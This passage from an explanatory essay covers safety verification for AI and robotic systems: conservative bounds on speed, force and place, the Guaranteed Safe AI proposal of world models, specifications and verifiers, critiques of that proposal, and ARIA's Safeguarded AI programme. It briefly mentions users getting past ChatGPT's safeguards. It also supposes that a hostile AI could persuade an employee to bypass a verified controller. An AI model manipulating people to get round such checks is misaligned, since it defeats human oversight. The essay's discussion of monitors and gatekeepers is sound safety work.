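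The noise bound must come from a source other than the recordings. Suppose disturbances can reach 0.3 and the true value of $a$ is 0.95. The two recordings are still possible, with disturbances of −0.1 and −0.28. But from a state of 3, the system moves to 2.85 even without any disturbance, which is outside the computed interval. This error is undetectable from the recordings because they also fit the smaller bound. The recordings would rule out a bound of 0.01, since no value of $a$ fits both with so little noise.

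This approach doesn't require knowing $a$, but it still requires a bound and the right kind of equation. For nonlinear systems, a limit on how fast the dynamics can change replaces the linear form. The recordings must also be informative. If every recorded state were between −0.01 and 0.01, a disturbance of 0.1 would hide the effect of almost any $a$.

### Limiting speed, force or place

Engineers can often change what the machine does until a crude model is good enough. The earlier car on an oily road can brake at only 1 m/s², so it needs 200 m to stop from 20 m/s, but 12.5 m from 5 m/s and 2 m from 2 m/s. A designer who knows only that the road always allows braking of at least 1 m/s² can therefore still build a safe vehicle for a factory yard. Koschi and Althoff chose 2 m/s for their passive safety test in a car park. The drawback is longer travel times, since a 10 km trip at that speed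 takes 83 minutes.

A limit on a robot arm's motor force usually needs a speed limit as well, because it bounds how hard the arm can press but not how hard it can strike when it is carrying momentum. If a mass $m$ hits a surface that acts like a spring of stiffness $k$ at speed $v$ with the motors off, the peak force is $v\sqrt{mk}$. For 10 kg and 40,000 N/m, that is 632 N at 1 m/s and 126 N at 0.2 m/s.

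Limiting where people can go may even make up for a variable missing from the model. If nobody can stand near the arm, a dropped part can't hit anyone, whatever the gripper's pressure, so the designer only needs to know how far a part can travel. A part released 1 m above the floor while moving horizontally at 2 m/s lands 0.9 m away, so the fence has to be more than 0.9 m beyond the arm's reach, with extra room for bouncing and rolling.

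These limits must hold even if the learning controller misbehaves. A fence or a weak motor meets this condition, but a software speed limiter depends on a speed sensor, so the safety model has to cover sensor faults too.

If no limit makes the machine both safe and useful, the remaining option is not to deploy it. This requires no model of the machine, but it can also be dangerous. If the robot would have replaced a person who inspects damaged buildings, that person has to keep going inside. Engineers then have to compare the risk of using the robot with the risk to the inspector, and a rough estimate of each may be more useful than a failed attempt to prove the robot safe.

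### Guaranteed safe AI

The machines in these examples have few variables. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want quantitative safety guarantees for a much wider range of AI systems, including those that act on biology or the economy. Their approach requires three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

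Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and over-approximate these effects where feasible, which is close to what Krasowski and colleagues require of a safety model. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that tests alone aren't enough, because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

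Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if someone succeeded in building them:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the program |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models with probabilities, which testers compare with models made by people |
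| 3 | Cause-and-effect models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The levels provide different kinds of evidence for conformance. A Level 1 simulator can predict well on average and still leave out rare events. Experts auditing a Level 3 model may find a wrong equation more easily than a missing one. Level 4 includes a proof of containment, but the proof starts from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues note that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Level 5 suits a requirement such as "the program never commands more than 100 N", but whether anyone gets hurt depends on the world outside the program. One system can combine levels, for example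 by using stronger models for its sensors than for its social surroundings.

The world model has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where the possibilities have probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where there is only a set of possibilities. The drone model by Badings and colleagues combined both, with probabilities for the wind and an interval for the mass. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest learning a probability distribution over many candidate world models. Calculating this distribution exactly is usually infeasible, so they propose neural networks and sampling methods that approach it as computing power grows.

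For people, "Conformant Models for Safety Verification" proposes a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier has to check. Koschi and Althoff predict such sets for pedestrians, and the results are useful because nobody can walk far in two seconds. There is no comparable limit on what a reader might do with a piece of advice over the following year. If the set included everything the reader might do, the AI could be left with no advice that passes the check.

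A guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each step, a policy that is safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in the world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if it is one in a million. $\epsilon$ still has to be estimated, which raises the problems of sampling and changing conditions again.

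### The dispute over biology, society and the physical world

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world or complete measurements of its present state. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, replied to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. She adds that a runtime monitor with a cautious fallback can help catch remaining errors in the model.

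The safety model of the car on the wet road supports her point because it works without a complete description of the road. But conservative bounds answer the objection only if someone can establish them and they leave the system enough freedom to act.

Dickson also thought supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme described below, replied that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm.

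A valid proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson gives the example of a DNA synthesis machine whose buyer may have no practical way to confirm that its circuits and parts match those in the proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Ammann treats this as a problem that needs further work, because outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in front of them.

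Conservative bounds are hardest to apply in biology. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a human body in molecular detail. Ammann proposes checking only one step necessary for infection, the virus's entry into a human cell. A program would examine every pairing of a viral protein with a human cell-surface protein and determine whether it could let the virus in. If no pairing can, the virus can't infect a person. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

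This has the right form for a safety proof because it replaces an exact prediction with a conservative condition. It still requires a model of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous pairing. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biology such proposals need is far beyond the state of the art, and compares the gap to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann accepts that her full plan for protecting against dangerous biology is too hard for current capabilities. The specification is also narrow, because a virus that kills crops would pass a check for human infection.

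Steve Omohundro, another co-author, offered a simpler solution in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the machine would make only those. The proof would then need to model only the machine and possible attempts to tamper with it, not the human body. The board would make the biological judgement and could be wrong, but a short list of well-studied sequences is much easier to get right than a rule for all sequences.

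Social effects are harder to bound in this way. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms people depends on who reads it, what they already believe and where they repeat it. Dickson pointed out that a modeller can't know in advance whose minds to include. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

Ammann agrees that the approach isn't promising for chatbots. She recommends it for fields that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Many narrow applications could together cover a large part of the economy, and better-protected infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do.

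One commenter, who had attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, called the agenda "vaporware". He or she complained that its supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that the work is important. Ammann's answer only partly closes this gap. A proved controller for a power station can reject a dangerous command from an AI, but it can't stop the AI from persuading an employee to bypass the controller. Another commenter asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, which this case would require.

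Runtime monitoring is useful even to someone who believes they have a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional on the model, and a monitor checks that condition. The commenter who wrote "vaporware" was therefore mistaken to consider monitoring pointless in that case.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a planner needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs one that contains everything that could go wrong. The planner's model could also be a neural network that nobody can audit.

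A stronger argument for world models is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Engineers can inspect and challenge a written assumption, even if they can't prove it.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to test these ideas through a £59 million programme, with Dalrymple as its first director. According to Ammann, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a program that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

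The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding in April 2025 to develop guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. One Oxford team planned to use PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic models, to analyse AI that automates business processes.

Dalrymple then stopped the programme's selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explains that AI companies were advancing faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the required capabilities would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine learning work to general tools for mathematical modelling and proof. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for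 connections between critical systems such as power grids.

ARIA later shifted its applications to cybersecurity as well. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that the planned second funding round for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical processes, won't go ahead, though first-round projects will continue to their scheduled end. ARIA again cites the speed of AI progress, and Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Eight new projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. A further call, open until 31 October 2026, offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to *ARIA*, a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect.

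Software is easier to verify than the physical world because a program is already a formal object, so a proof can be about the code itself instead of an approximation fitted to measurements. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Hardware can still deviate from its specification, but by much less than a pedestrian or a virus can deviate from a model. Success in cybersecurity would be valuable, but it would not show that anyone can build adequate models of biology or society.

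ARIA's physical applications were at an earlier stage by late 2026. One team that ARIA highlights, working on medicine supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses, but was still building and testing solutions with industrial partners. ARIA reported no finished physical system operating under a guarantee from a checked world model. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

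Other recent work on world models also leaves containment an open question. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models suitable for both prediction and formal analysis. It cites earlier research in which the error from simplifying the world could be measured, but presents the combined system as a vision. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate prediction alone doesn't make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates.

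A robot's success doesn't prove that its model is conformant either. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. Its designers modeled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. This shows that the springs were a good approximation, but the simulation had no certified error bound, so we can't conclude that they covered every bounce.

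Pek and Althoff's experiments with a BMW came closer to the full proposal, though only in a narrow domain. Their set-based predictions were the world model, the specification required the car to avoid the predicted sets, and a program checked each plan before the car followed it. The guarantee still depended on the assumed limits on other road users' behavior.
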